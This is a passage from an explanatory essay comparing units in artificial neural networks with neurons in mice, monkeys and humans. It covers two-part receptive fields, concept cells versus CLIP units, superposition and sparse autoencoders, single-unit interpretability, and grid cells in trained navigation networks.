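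Overnight, the team trained artificial networks to predict each neuron's response to any photograph. People often call such a model a digital twin because it imitates particular neurons in a particular animal. All the neurons shared three convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position, and each neuron had its own weighted sum of the output. Other parts of the model corrected for eye movements, running speed and pupil size. The team tested the twin on 100 photographs not used in training. For each neuron, they divided the correlation between predicted and recorded responses by the highest correlation that the neuron's own variability allowed. The median was 0.71 across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice. This is about as good as other leading models of mouse V1, but it leaves a fair amount of the neurons' activity unexplained.

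For each neuron that they studied further, the researchers used the twin to find the single image with the highest predicted response, $r_{\max}$. Then they generated 20 images that should all excite the neuron but look as different as possible, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_i \max\Big(0.85 - \frac{r_i}{r_{\max}},\,0\Big) - \lambda \min_{i,j} d(I_i, I_j)$$

The first term penalises any image $I_i$ whose predicted response $r_i$ is less than 85% of the maximum. The second rewards the distance $d$ between the two most similar images in the set, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this reward. This is much like the varied batches that Schubert and colleagues used, except that the target is a model of a neuron instead of a unit in the network under study.

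The researchers then showed the images to the same neurons. Across 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best single image, fairly close to the predicted 85%.

### Cells with two-part receptive fields

For some neurons the 20 images were almost identical, as they would be for a simple cell. A few neurons behaved like complex cells. But for many others, one part of the image stayed the same while the other part changed, as if it were cropped from different places in a single texture. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance, and the two parts the fixed and variable subfields.

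To test the description, the researchers built two kinds of new images and showed them to living mice. Images that filled the whole receptive field with random pieces of a texture chosen to suit the neuron produced only 31% of the response to the original varied images. Images that used the texture only in the variable subfield and left the fixed subfield unchanged produced 86%. So these neurons tolerate shifts in the variable subfield much more than in the fixed one.

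The neurons resemble the network units in how they respond to spatial frequency, since 76.5% of them preferred a higher frequency in the variable subfield than in the fixed one. To test whether this might help a mouse see where objects end, the team ran more than a million patches of bird photographs through the twin. The patches with the highest predicted responses contained the bird's outline more often than random patches did. For 51.4% of the neurons, the two subfields also lined up with the bird and its background better in these patches than in random ones, while for 4.9% they lined up worse.

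The researchers also tested images that kept only the birds' outlines, with gratings in place of the birds and backgrounds. Of the neurons, 99.1% preferred an image with an outline to one with a single grating throughout. The gratings in the preferred image differed across the outline only in frequency for 39.2% of neurons, only in orientation for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. The variable subfield tended to match the finer grating, whether that grating filled the bird or the background. The network's detectors also follow the change in frequency rather than the object.

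These boundary tests used only the twin. The mice never saw the bird photographs or the outlined gratings, so the evidence that the cells help find boundaries is much weaker than the evidence that their receptive fields have two parts. Frequency also explains only a little of the predicted response to natural images. Its median correlation with that response was 0.09 for the variable subfield and −0.14 for the fixed one.

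### Whether the twin could have invented the cells

The twin is a convolutional network, and such networks readily develop high-low frequency detectors. The synthetic images may therefore reflect the twin more than the mouse, in which case the researchers would have compared one artificial network with another. Olah's doubt about images generated from an imitation of a neuron applies here too.

Alexander Ecker, who worked on the study, answered in the University of Göttingen's *How mice see* (2026) that the images are "not fantasies of our AI model", because the experiments in living mice confirmed the predictions. That is good evidence, but it does not by itself show that the neurons need both parts of the image. Ding and colleagues tested this by hiding one part at a time. The response fell to 33% when they hid the variable subfield and to 74% when they hid the fixed one. Filling the fixed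 subfield with random pieces of photographs also reduced the response, to 55%. For the two-part structure, these results largely answer Olah's doubt.

The team also checked that the neurons weren't responding to just anything that looked roughly like their best image. They used control images that were closer to the best image, pixel by pixel, than any of the varied images were. Randomly altered versions of the best image produced 55% of the response that the varied images did, and similar-looking pieces of photographs produced 63%.

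Perhaps the most useful control used simulated neurons. The researchers programmed 60 textbook simple cells and 60 complex cells, simulated their noisy responses to 5,000 photographs, and trained the same kind of twin on those responses. The method recovered the tolerance that each type should have. The simulated cells showed almost no difference in frequency between the subfields, and most preferred a single grating to an outline. So neither the convolutional twin nor the photographs produce the pattern automatically. This is reassuring because InceptionV1 learned from the same photograph collection, ImageNet, and many photographs show a sharp subject in front of a blurred background.

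The team trained the twin on the mouse responses, so its features did not come from an object-recognition network either. A different network design and a different way of generating images gave similar results. Electrode recordings, which pick up spikes directly, gave similar measures of two-part structure, so that structure is unlikely to be an artifact of calcium imaging. Separate models for trials with small and large eye movements also gave similar results.

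Evidence that mouse receptive fields are uneven also comes from experiments without synthetic images. In *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice*, Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues used small patches of moving gratings and found that orientation tuning varies within a receptive field. They contrast this with the more regular receptive fields of primates, so monkeys and people may not have the same two-part cells.

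Even if the synthetic images are entirely accurate, they only describe what a neuron does near the top of its response range, which few natural images reach. Of 41 million pieces of photographs, only 0.006% had predicted responses as high as those to the synthetic images. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes many cells in mouse visual cortex that respond across a broad range of images. The most exciting images would be an especially incomplete summary of those cells.

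### How close the match is

In their discussion section, Ding and colleagues write that the property they found "closely parallels" the detectors in artificial networks and "may be a common feature shared between biological and artificial visual systems". This is a reasonable suggestion, but they did not test it by measuring the network's units in the same way as the neurons.

They had made a stronger claim in the abstract of a preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), suggesting that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems". The published abstract does not mention artificial networks. Andreas Tolias, the senior author, has since said in Eyesmart's *Stanford Research Rewrites What We Know About Early Visual Processing* (2026) that such detectors "may be a fundamental solution for boundary detection".

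The units and the neurons have broadly similar tuning. Both respond to a fine pattern beside a coarse one, and both could help find boundaries. But the mouse neurons seem more selective. The network builds its detectors from groups that respond to high or low frequency in general, so a detector seems to need no particular pattern on either side. A typical two-part neuron needs a specific pattern in its fixed subfield and prefers its own texture in the variable one. Using textures from other neurons reduced the response to 74%. In the preprint, Ding and colleagues also tested images in which both parts varied, which are closer to what a high-low frequency detector would respond to. The twin's response to these was only 69% of its response to the two-part images.

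The two features may also differ in how common they are. The 15 detectors are a small family among the roughly 1,000 units in InceptionV1's early layers, whereas most of the mouse neurons show some preference for higher frequencies in the variable subfield. A weak version of this preference may be widespread in InceptionV1 too. Anyone could check by generating the same kind of image sets for all the network's early units and calculating the same scores, which would be far easier than another experiment on mice.

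### What 706 connections can show

Nobody yet knows whether the mouse's two-part cells combine the same kinds of inputs as the network's units. A cell might combine inputs that prefer fine patterns on one side with inputs that prefer coarse patterns on the other. But the fixed subfield resembles a simple cell and the variable one resembles a complex cell, so the inputs could differ mainly in how much shifting of the pattern they tolerate. Some of the computation might even take place within the dendrites of a single neuron. The same problem arises with grid cells, which help animals navigate. Their tuning in networks matches their tuning in brains, but the mechanisms may differ.

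Ding and colleagues studied the wiring between neurons using MICrONS, a dataset from a mouse in which other researchers had recorded more than 75,000 neurons and then traced connections in the same tissue with an electron microscope. Selecting neurons with reliable responses left 19 sending neurons and 570 receiving neurons in the upper layers of V1, with 706 connected pairs between them. They compared the connected pairs with pairs whose branches passed close to each other without forming a synapse.

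The comparison used a diversity index, which is about 0 for an ideal simple cell and 1 for an ideal complex cell. The index rose from sender to receiver by an average of 0.16 in connected pairs and 0.14 in unconnected pairs. Senders with a low index also formed more synapses for a given length of contact. These results suggest a hierarchy within the upper layers, in which less tolerant cells send signals to more tolerant ones, although the difference between 0.16 and 0.14 is small and only just statistically significant.

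Such a hierarchy is compatible with many circuits, including the network's. To show that the circuits match, researchers would need to know which frequencies a two-part cell's inputs prefer and where in its receptive field each input responds. The diversity index measures neither. The data also cover the outputs of 19 neurons, not all the inputs to any one neuron. They include 706 connections onto 570 cells, an average of about 1.2 inputs per cell, while a cortical neuron receives thousands.

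The pairs are also all excitatory. In InceptionV1, each ingredient excites the detector from one side and inhibits it equally strongly from the other. As with the curve detectors, a cortical version would probably need inhibitory cells, which the analysis leaves out. Ding and colleagues expect that a more complete wiring map will let researchers study how several inputs together shape a two-part cell.

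### Edges, curves and the order of discovery

Edge detectors are the oldest parallel between image networks and brains. Hubel and Wiesel had described simple and complex cells in cats by 1962, and *Jan's Shortform* lists studies that found orientation-selective neurons in fruit flies, turtles, pigeons and macaques. Decades later, researchers found that image networks also learn edge filters. Neuroscientists had also reported cells tuned to curves in the visual cortex of macaques before anyone studied the curve detectors in InceptionV1.

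These parallels are real, but they are weaker evidence that vision has universal features because the detectors were found in animals first. The design of convolutional networks borrows from Hubel and Wiesel's idea that cells combine simpler detectors from an earlier stage, so the networks may develop familiar detectors partly because of their design. People who already know about edge and curve cells also know what to look for. With so many early units and decades of animal results to compare, someone was likely to find pairs that look alike.

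High-low frequency detectors still have the first problem, because the networks that contain them are convolutional. They mostly avoid the second, because Olah and colleagues made their suggestion about animals before they knew of any such cells, and the suggestion could have been wrong. The detectors are one of the best cases so far for researchers who think single components can be compared directly.

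Ding and colleagues do not seem to have set out to test that suggestion. In a 2022 conference abstract, *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, they described cells that tolerate shifts of a pattern within one region of the receptive field, but mentioned neither a difference in frequency nor the network detectors. It is therefore unlikely that they found two-part cells because they hoped to match a network. But this also means that nobody had decided in advance how similar the cells would have to be to count as a match, and the researchers drew the parallel after they knew about both. A stricter test would set that standard first, and would also count the unexpected network features that neuroscientists look for in animals and fail to find.

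## Concept neurons and mixed neurons in brains and networks

The best-known resemblance between networks and brains is that some cells in the human brain respond to one particular person, whether in a photograph, a drawing or a written name, and some units in an image network do much the same. These responses are much more abstract than those of high-low frequency detectors, which respond to a simple visual pattern. But many other cells and units respond to several things that seem unrelated. If such mixtures are arbitrary, we have no reason to expect the same ones in a network and a brain, and single units would be a poor basis for comparison.

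### Halle Berry and Spider-Man

In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues published recordings from eight people with severe epilepsy. Doctors had implanted electrodes in each patient's medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus, to find where the seizures began. Each patient first looked at roughly a hundred pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures made a cell fire, then showed the patient several different views of the same person or thing. One cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her masked as Catwoman, and her written name, but not to pictures of somebody else in the Catwoman costume.

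Neuroscientists call these concept cells, but a single cell can respond to more than one concept. A cell that responded to Jennifer Aniston also responded, in a later session, to Lisa Kudrow, who starred in the same television series. The patients had seen only about a hundred pictures, so if each cell responded to only one concept, the researchers would have been very unlikely to find it. Some of the same researchers later estimated that each concept cell responds to between 50 and 150 of the things a person knows.

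In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues found units with similar tuning in CLIP, an OpenAI network that learned to match about 400 million pictures with their captions. The units are in the part of CLIP that processes images, which is separate from the part that processes text, so they receive a written name only as a picture of letters. The team generated images that excited each unit and looked through the photographs that activated it most. One unit responded to Spider-Man in photographs and drawings, to spiders, and to the written word "spider". Others responded to real people, including Donald Trump.

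CLIP also made a mistake that people don't make. When the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the picture as an iPod with 99.7% confidence. A person who reads the label may think of an iPod but still sees an apple. The mistake is closely related to the property that makes these units resemble concept cells. If a unit responds the same way to a thing and to its name, its response doesn't show which of them was in the picture. That information has to come from elsewhere in the network, and CLIP evidently made too little use of it.

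Concept cells and CLIP's units probably also have different functions. Concept cells typically start to fire about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, well after the visual areas have responded. People with damage to the hippocampus can still recognise familiar objects but have trouble forming new memories, which suggests that concept cells contribute more to memory than to recognition. CLIP's units, by contrast, feed directly into the comparison between picture and caption. The cells and units are strikingly similar in tuning, but nobody has compared their circuits.

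Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, compare concept cells with several findings in networks, including a "Golden Gate Bridge feature" in a language model. That feature is a pattern across many units, so no single part of it corresponds to a cell. Serre and Pavlick think that many computations are best described in terms of such patterns. For example, researchers can add one fixed direction to a language model's activity to turn "good" into "bad", and another to turn "good" into the Spanish "bueno". If human concepts are organised similarly, neuroscientists should be able to recover such relations by adding and subtracting patterns of brain activity. That prediction could be correct even if no cell in the brain resembled any unit in the model.

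### Neurons that respond to combinations

Concept cells are unusual. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex instead respond to a combination of what an animal saw, when it saw it and what it has to do next. This property is called mixed selectivity, and one form of it makes some computations much easier.

Suppose that $x$ and $y$ are two task variables, each either 0 or 1, and that a neuron's response is

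$$r = \alpha x + \beta y + \gamma xy$$

If only $\alpha$ is nonzero, the neuron is selective for $x$ alone. If only $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nonzero, its selectivity is mixed but linear, since the effect of $x$ does not depend on $y$. If $\gamma$ is nonzero, the effect of $x$ depends on $y$, and the mixing is nonlinear. A single artificial unit cannot compute XOR from $x$ and $y$ alone, but it can if another neuron supplies the product $xy$, because the weighted sum $x + y - 2xy$ is 1 when exactly one variable is on and 0 otherwise. Populations with nonlinear mixing therefore allow a simple downstream cell to distinguish many more combinations of conditions.

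Mattia Rigotti and colleagues showed in 2013 that this may matter for behaviour. They analysed 237 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys that had to remember a sequence of two objects and then either recognise or reproduce it. When the monkeys made mistakes, the researchers could still decode which objects the monkeys had seen, but the nonlinear mixing declined, and with it the number of ways a weighted sum could separate the conditions. Hu and colleagues cite this work in their warning about single neurons. However, the link to mistakes is a correlation, since nobody removed the nonlinear mixing to see whether the monkeys would fail.

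### More features than units

Artificial units are often mixed as well. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) gives the example of a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Interpretability researchers call such units polysemantic. For several years, their leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network has more features to represent than units, so it assigns the features to overlapping directions.

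Three features can share two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$(1, 0), \quad \big(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\big), \quad \big(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\big)$$

To read a feature, a later unit multiplies the activity by that feature's direction, adds up the results and sets negative sums to zero. If only the first feature is present, it reads as 1 and the other two sums, both −0.5, become zero, so all three readings are correct. But if the first two features are both present, the activity is $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$ and each reads as only 0.5. The scheme works well when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. A network that can represent many things, only a few of which appear in any one picture or sentence, could use far fewer units this way.

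Mixed selectivity and superposition are easy to confuse because both involve polysemantic units, which respond to several things. Mixed selectivity describes a unit's tuning, which researchers can measure directly, while superposition is a hypothesis about why the tuning is mixed. Superposition requires more features than units. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways units can be polysemantic without superposition. The features may have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the units, the network may represent them nonlinearly, or its representation may not consist of separate features at all.

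Mixed selectivity and superposition also have different benefits. In the monkey experiment, neural activity spread a few task variables over many dimensions, which made the variables easier to combine. Superposition squeezes many features into few dimensions, which causes interference. A brain area might do both, since the prefrontal cortex has to handle far more than one laboratory task, but evidence for mixed selectivity is not yet evidence for superposition. Writers sometimes conflate the two. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, writes that biological neurons typically encode several concepts "in superposition", and gives the example of dopamine neurons that respond to both the value of a stimulus and its salience. These neurons certainly show mixed selectivity, but the example doesn't show superposition, because a large number of neurons can represent two variables without running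 short of dimensions.

### A code turned by 45 degrees

Units can look mixed simply because of the axes along which a system represents its features. Take two features with strengths $a$ and $b$, and a network in which unit 1 outputs $a$ and unit 2 outputs $b$. Each unit responds to one thing. Now rotate the code by 45 degrees, so that a second network's units output

$$v_1 = \frac{a - b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v_2 = \frac{a + b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

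| Features present | Original units | Rotated units |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ only | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| $b$ only | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| both | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

The rotation has lost no information, because $a = (v_1 + v_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = (v_2 - v_1)/\sqrt{2}$. It has also preserved the distances between patterns, so the patterns for $a$ alone and $b$ alone are 1.41 apart in both networks. But the tuning of each unit has changed. Unit $v_2$ responds to either feature, and $v_1$ rises with $a$, falls with $b$ and is zero when both are present. Both units are mixed, although there are only two features and no superposition.

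Most common methods for comparing networks with brains cannot detect this change. A weighted sum of the rotated units, with both weights equal to 0.71, predicts the original unit 1 perfectly. The encoding scores common in work on vision and language rely on such fits. Representational similarity analysis, which compares two systems by the distances between their responses to pairs of stimuli, also gives a perfect score, because rotation does not change those distances. These methods test whether two systems carry the same information in a similar arrangement, so a high score does not show that any unit in the network is tuned like any cell in the brain.

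A measure that pairs units one to one does detect the rotation. If $a$ and $b$ vary independently and by equal amounts, the best pairing of original and rotated units has a correlation of only 0.71. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) extends this idea to systems with different numbers of units by partially matching one unit to several others.

The function that each unit applies makes some axes different from others, as in Yamins and Nayebi's proof. In a purely linear system, the choice of axes would be arbitrary and tuning would hardly matter. But suppose the rotated units set negative values to zero. Then $a = 1, b = 1$ and $a = 0, b = 2$ both produce the output (0, 1.41), so no later layer can separate them, although the original units would have kept them distinct.

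### Whether brains and networks share axes

If certain axes are better for a given kind of input, brains and networks may both have come to use them. One test is to measure how well the units of two systems match one to one, then randomly rotate one system's axes and measure again. If the match gets worse, the two systems' original axes had something in common.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, developed methods to look for such axes and applied them to several kinds of brain data and to convolutional networks trained on natural images or sounds. The axes they found were consistent across individuals, across networks with different designs and training goals, and between brains and networks that process the same sense. Their measures also distinguished models that scored about equally well as accounts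 of the brain under standard methods.

This is better evidence for comparing single units than any one matched pair, because it covers whole populations and does not depend on somebody noticing a resemblance. But axes can be consistent without being identical, and the summary Khosla and colleagues presented does not include effect sizes. Comparisons between people also usually rely on brain imaging, which combines the activity of many thousands of cells in each measurement. Shared axes at that scale might reflect patches of cortex whose cells share a preference, such as for faces, rather than individual cells that match across people.

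Artificial networks, like brains, develop units for categories such as faces, places and food. The importance of these things to people might explain the cells or patches in brains, but nothing in a network's training reflects the need to eat. Some axes might instead be shared because they help with the task. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*. They trained 180 small image classifiers of two designs, rewarding some for matching the axes of a reference network and others for departing from them. In every layer, the networks that matched the reference classified images more accurately, and the gap grew in deeper layers.

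That supports the idea, but the test does not isolate the effect of axes, because it used Khosla and Williams's measure of alignment, which is sensitive to the population's arrangement as well as to individual tuning. A network trained to score badly on this measure may therefore have lost useful information along with the useful axes. Robinson (2025) lists other candidate causes: pressure to keep few units active, to separate the independent causes of an image, and to keep connections short, as well as the function that each unit applies.

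Systems can also have much in common without sharing axes. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions of activity from image networks with different designs, tasks and training data. The dimensions that recurred across networks were also the ones most similar to human brain activity. A network could be reduced to fewer than ten of them with little effect on its similarity to the brain. But each of these dimensions can be a combination of many units, so the result would hold equally well for the rotated code and the original.

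### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who believed that superposition had scrambled their networks' units looked for the underlying features with a method that vision scientists had developed in the 1990s. Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked what small set of patterns could best rebuild patches of natural photographs. They represented each patch $I$ as a sum of patterns $\phi_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and looked for patterns that minimised

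$$\Big\|I - \sum_i a_i \phi_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt patch and the second penalises the use of many patterns at once. The learned patterns were small, oriented edges, much like the receptive fields of simple cells in V1. This resemblance was an influential argument that V1 might use a sparse code.

A sparse autoencoder applies nearly the same objective to the activity inside a network. It is a small second network that takes the activity $x$ of a layer, converts it into a much longer list of features $f$, and tries to rebuild $x$:

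$$f = \max(0,\, Wx + c), \qquad \hat{x} = Vf + d$$

A sparse autoencoder is trained to minimise $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$, where $x$ is a layer's activity, $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction, $f$ is a list of feature activations and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The list can separate features that share the same units because it is longer than the layer and most of its entries are zero at any moment. Sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every image, whereas the autoencoder learns one set of weights that computes the list in a single step.

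Researchers have also brought the method back to biology. Ba and colleagues built a related network that explains a neuron's spikes as the sum of a few brief responses to events, each with its own time and strength. The network separated the value and salience components in dopamine neurons using single trials instead of averages. They also applied it to neurons that respond to whisker movements or odours. Ba asks whether such components are the true ones, since a person usually has to inspect and label them.

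Hu and colleagues, citing work by Patrick Leask and others, point out that autoencoder features do not form a unique decomposition. A researcher has to choose how many features to allow, and a larger autoencoder can divide features up differently from a smaller one, as well as add new ones. When Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first, a feature for Einstein split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The mathematics does not determine whether Einstein is one feature or several. Hu and colleagues also cite evidence that autoencoders trained separately on the same network yield different individual features, although the space the features span together is reproducible.

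A serious problem for comparing autoencoder features with single cells is that a feature tuned like a concept cell might disappear with a different dictionary size. It is also fairly easy to find a good match to some cell among thousands or millions of features. Matching the space that several features span would be safer, but that would again compare populations rather than single cells.

### The return to single units

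In 2026, several groups argued that interpretability researchers had given up on single units too soon. These groups mostly studied units in a transformer's MLP layers, the parts between the attention steps. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that these units give as sparse a description of a model's computations as autoencoder features do.

Nick Cammarata, who had worked on the original studies of InceptionV1 and CLIP, made the most sweeping case in October. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes InceptionV1's messy units to its architecture and to weak tools. Almost none of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the network's size and training data the same but changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, and then found 99% to 100% of the last-layer units easy to interpret.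 If superposition came from a shortage of units, smaller versions of the network should have combined unrelated things in the same unit. Instead, across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had coarser units, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car.

Cammarata also withdraws an example that helped establish superposition. In *Zoom In*, he and Olah described a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog units, and they assumed that later units recovered the car feature. Cammarata says that no later unit reads that combination of dog units.

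For language models, Cammarata counts a unit's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. Some units that look mixed have jobs that developed from one another. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This complicates comparisons with brains, since a unit whose jobs are connected by accidents of spelling is unlikely to have a biological counterpart.

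Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested related claims on another Qwen model. When they set the weakest 92.2% of unit activations to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote a short description of each unit, and a judge model using these descriptions was 95% accurate at telling passages that activate a unit from random text. When the researchers removed a unit and simulated its strong activations from its description, the model regained 73% of the recoverable performance. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some units are polysemantic.

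*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units for each token, down from 37.9% to 21.5% within the Gemma 3 family, but the number of units needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A full explanation of what a large model does with one token therefore looks far from simple. This does not contradict the claim that most units have one job, because a larger model may do more jobs at once.

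In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap studied what a unit adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. Each unit in an MLP layer multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap translated these lists into words and tested their interpretations by switching units off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

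One example is a unit in a Llama model that was active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for another about the author of a Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper and the author is John, and in both cases the unit adds "John". Judged only by what activates it, the unit looks like an arbitrary mixture, and an automatic description of what activates it did not mention the name.

This result makes units more useful for explaining models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap could steer a model's behaviour with single units about as well as with trained methods. The result is much less useful for comparing models with brains. A unit can meet the "at once" condition while responding to unrelated things on different occasions, so meeting it doesn't show that the unit has one kind of tuning. Neuroscientists rarely know what a cell contributes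 to the cells that receive its signals, so if they had recorded the John unit as they record neurons, they would probably have called it mixed.

### When a single unit is a fair object of comparison

MLP units are better candidates for comparison with brain cells than the individual numbers in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition-style compression in the residual stream, where there is more need for it, but not in MLP units, where interference would cause too much noise. The rotation example gives another reason to treat them differently. Each MLP unit applies its own nonlinear function, so its axis matters to the computation. The residual stream mostly adds up contributions, so there is no comparable reason to treat its individual numbers as meaningful parts, and comparing one with a cell would make little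 sense.

Neurons also respond nonlinearly, and Srivastava and colleagues suggest that this may give brains preferred axes in the same way. This is plausible, but it has the same problem as Yamins and Nayebi's proof if much of a neuron's nonlinear computation happens in its dendrites.

Naming a neuron after the stimulus it responds to most strongly is also risky. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, published in eLife in November 2026, contrasts many neurons in macaque visual cortex with the traditional feature detector, which is silent until its feature appears. The researchers recorded 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, a later visual area, and kept the 648 whose responses a digital twin could predict well. They used the twins to predict responses to 1.2 million photographs, and generated images that would raise or lower each neuron's activity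 as much as possible.

Many of these neurons fired steadily even when the monkey looked at a grey screen. One specific visual feature raised their activity above this baseline, and a different one lowered it. In V1 the features were edges and gratings, and in V4 they included curves, textures and combinations of colours. Responses to other images varied gradually with how similar those images were to the ones that most excited or most suppressed the neuron. The same pattern appeared in the visual cortex of mice, but simulated simple and complex cells did not reproduce it. A network unit that matched such a cell only on the images that excite it most would capture only part of its behaviour.

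Comparing single units is therefore fair when a unit's axis matters to the computation and researchers have measured its responses over the whole range. Nobody has met the second condition for concept cells, because a patient can view only a limited number of pictures, and CLIP's units also have weaker responses that the images that activate them most do not reveal. The resemblance between concept cells and CLIP's units does show that both systems come to treat a person's face and name alike. It is much weaker evidence of shared parts than the axes that Khosla and colleagues found across whole populations, because people chose the pair for how well it seemed to match. But shared axes in a population do not establish that any particular pair matches either, and the brain may have no counterpart to CLIP's Spider-Man unit.

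## Grid cells in rats and in networks trained to navigate

Concept cells and CLIP's units probably do different jobs, so their similar tuning is hard to interpret. Grid cells seem to avoid this problem. These neurons fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around, and they probably help it keep track of where it is. Researchers have found units with much the same tuning in networks trained to keep track of position, so they can compare a distinctive, measurable pattern in two systems that share a task. But the pattern in the networks depends heavily on what researchers train them to output, and the networks that researchers have since analyzed in detail don't seem to track position the way the brain probably does.

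### Grid cells, modules and path integration

Grid cells, discovered in 2005, are in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region that sends signals to the hippocampus. *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* explains that place cells in the hippocampus usually fire in only one or two parts of a small laboratory enclosure. Each grid cell fires in many places, called firing fields, which lie at the corners of equilateral triangles that tile the floor. People call this lattice hexagonal because each field has six equally distant neighbours.

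In their review of theories of grid cells, Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, list four properties that a good theory should explain:

- The firing fields of each cell form a hexagonal lattice.
- Grid cells come in modules. The cells in a module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation, but each lattice is shifted relative to the others, so that together the cells cover the whole floor.
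- An animal has several modules with different spacings. Each spacing is very roughly 1.4 times the next smaller one.
- Each module has companion cells that fire on the same lattice, but only when the animal is heading in a particular direction. These are conjunctive cells.

Researchers most often link grid cells to path integration, the process of working out one's position from one's own movements. An animal in the dark can add up its steps and turns to estimate how far it has come and in which direction. Small errors accumulate, as *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* notes, so the method works best on short journeys.

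A simplified example shows why modules suit this job. In a corridor with 12 positions, numbered 0 to 11, place cells would need one cell for each position. Grid cells could instead use one module of three cells, whose activity repeats every three positions, and another of four cells, whose activity repeats every four. Position 7 activates cell 1 of the first module and cell 3 of the second (the remainders when 7 is divided by 3 and by 4), and no other position in the corridor activates both. Seven cells can therefore distinguish all 12 positions, and the advantage over place cells grows quickly with more modules. Updating is also easy, because a step to the right always moves the activity in each module to the next cell, wherever the animal is. Cells with several irregular fields could encode position with just as few neurons, but the animal would have to learn a separate updating rule for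 every combination of active cells.

The experimental evidence is good but not conclusive. Dorrell and Whittington cite a study in which mice without NMDA receptors in this part of the brain lost their grid patterns, kept other kinds of spatial tuning, and did worse at path integration. Their preprint called the behavioural evidence "specific and strong". The journal's reviewers objected that path integration is hard to isolate in rodents and that such results have other explanations, and Dorrell and Whittington agreed that they had overstated it. So even here, the claim that both systems perform the same function depends on an inference about the brain.

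### The first networks with grids

Most networks in this debate are recurrent, meaning that their units send signals to one another and so carry activity from one moment to the next. In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a network of 100 units to output a simulated animal's $x$ and $y$ coordinates in an arena, given its speed and direction. Training also penalised large weights and high activity.

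Some units developed several firing fields on a regular lattice. Others responded near a wall or in parallel stripes across the floor. The wall units appeared early in training and the grid-like units late. This roughly matches the order in young rats, which have border cells about two weeks after birth and mature grid cells at about four weeks. But the lattices were usually square in a square arena, whereas a rat's are hexagonal even in a square box. Cueva and Wei suggested that rats raised in a single square room might develop square lattices too.

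In the same year, Google DeepMind (2018) announced a larger system, built by Andrea Banino and colleagues, and called its units "strikingly similar" to grid cells. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, later calculated a grid score for each unit, which measures how closely the unit's activity map matches the sixfold symmetry of a hexagonal lattice. They found that DeepMind's units scored no higher than smoothed random noise.

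Sorscher and colleagues' own networks, which they had first described in 2019, did much better. They had up to 4,096 recurrent units, received the animal's velocity and had to output the activity of simulated place cells. When the team prevented the units' activity from going below zero, many units developed regular hexagonal lattices that look very like a rat's. With a mild penalty on the recurrent weights, the networks also went on tracking position after the simulated animal left the training arena. The paper's first highlight reads: "RNNs trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells." (An RNN is a recurrent neural network.)

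### How the output code makes a hexagon

That highlight omits an ingredient that proved at least as important, the shape of the simulated place cells. The target activity of each output unit depended on the animal's distance $d$ from that unit's preferred place. In a difference of Gaussians it is

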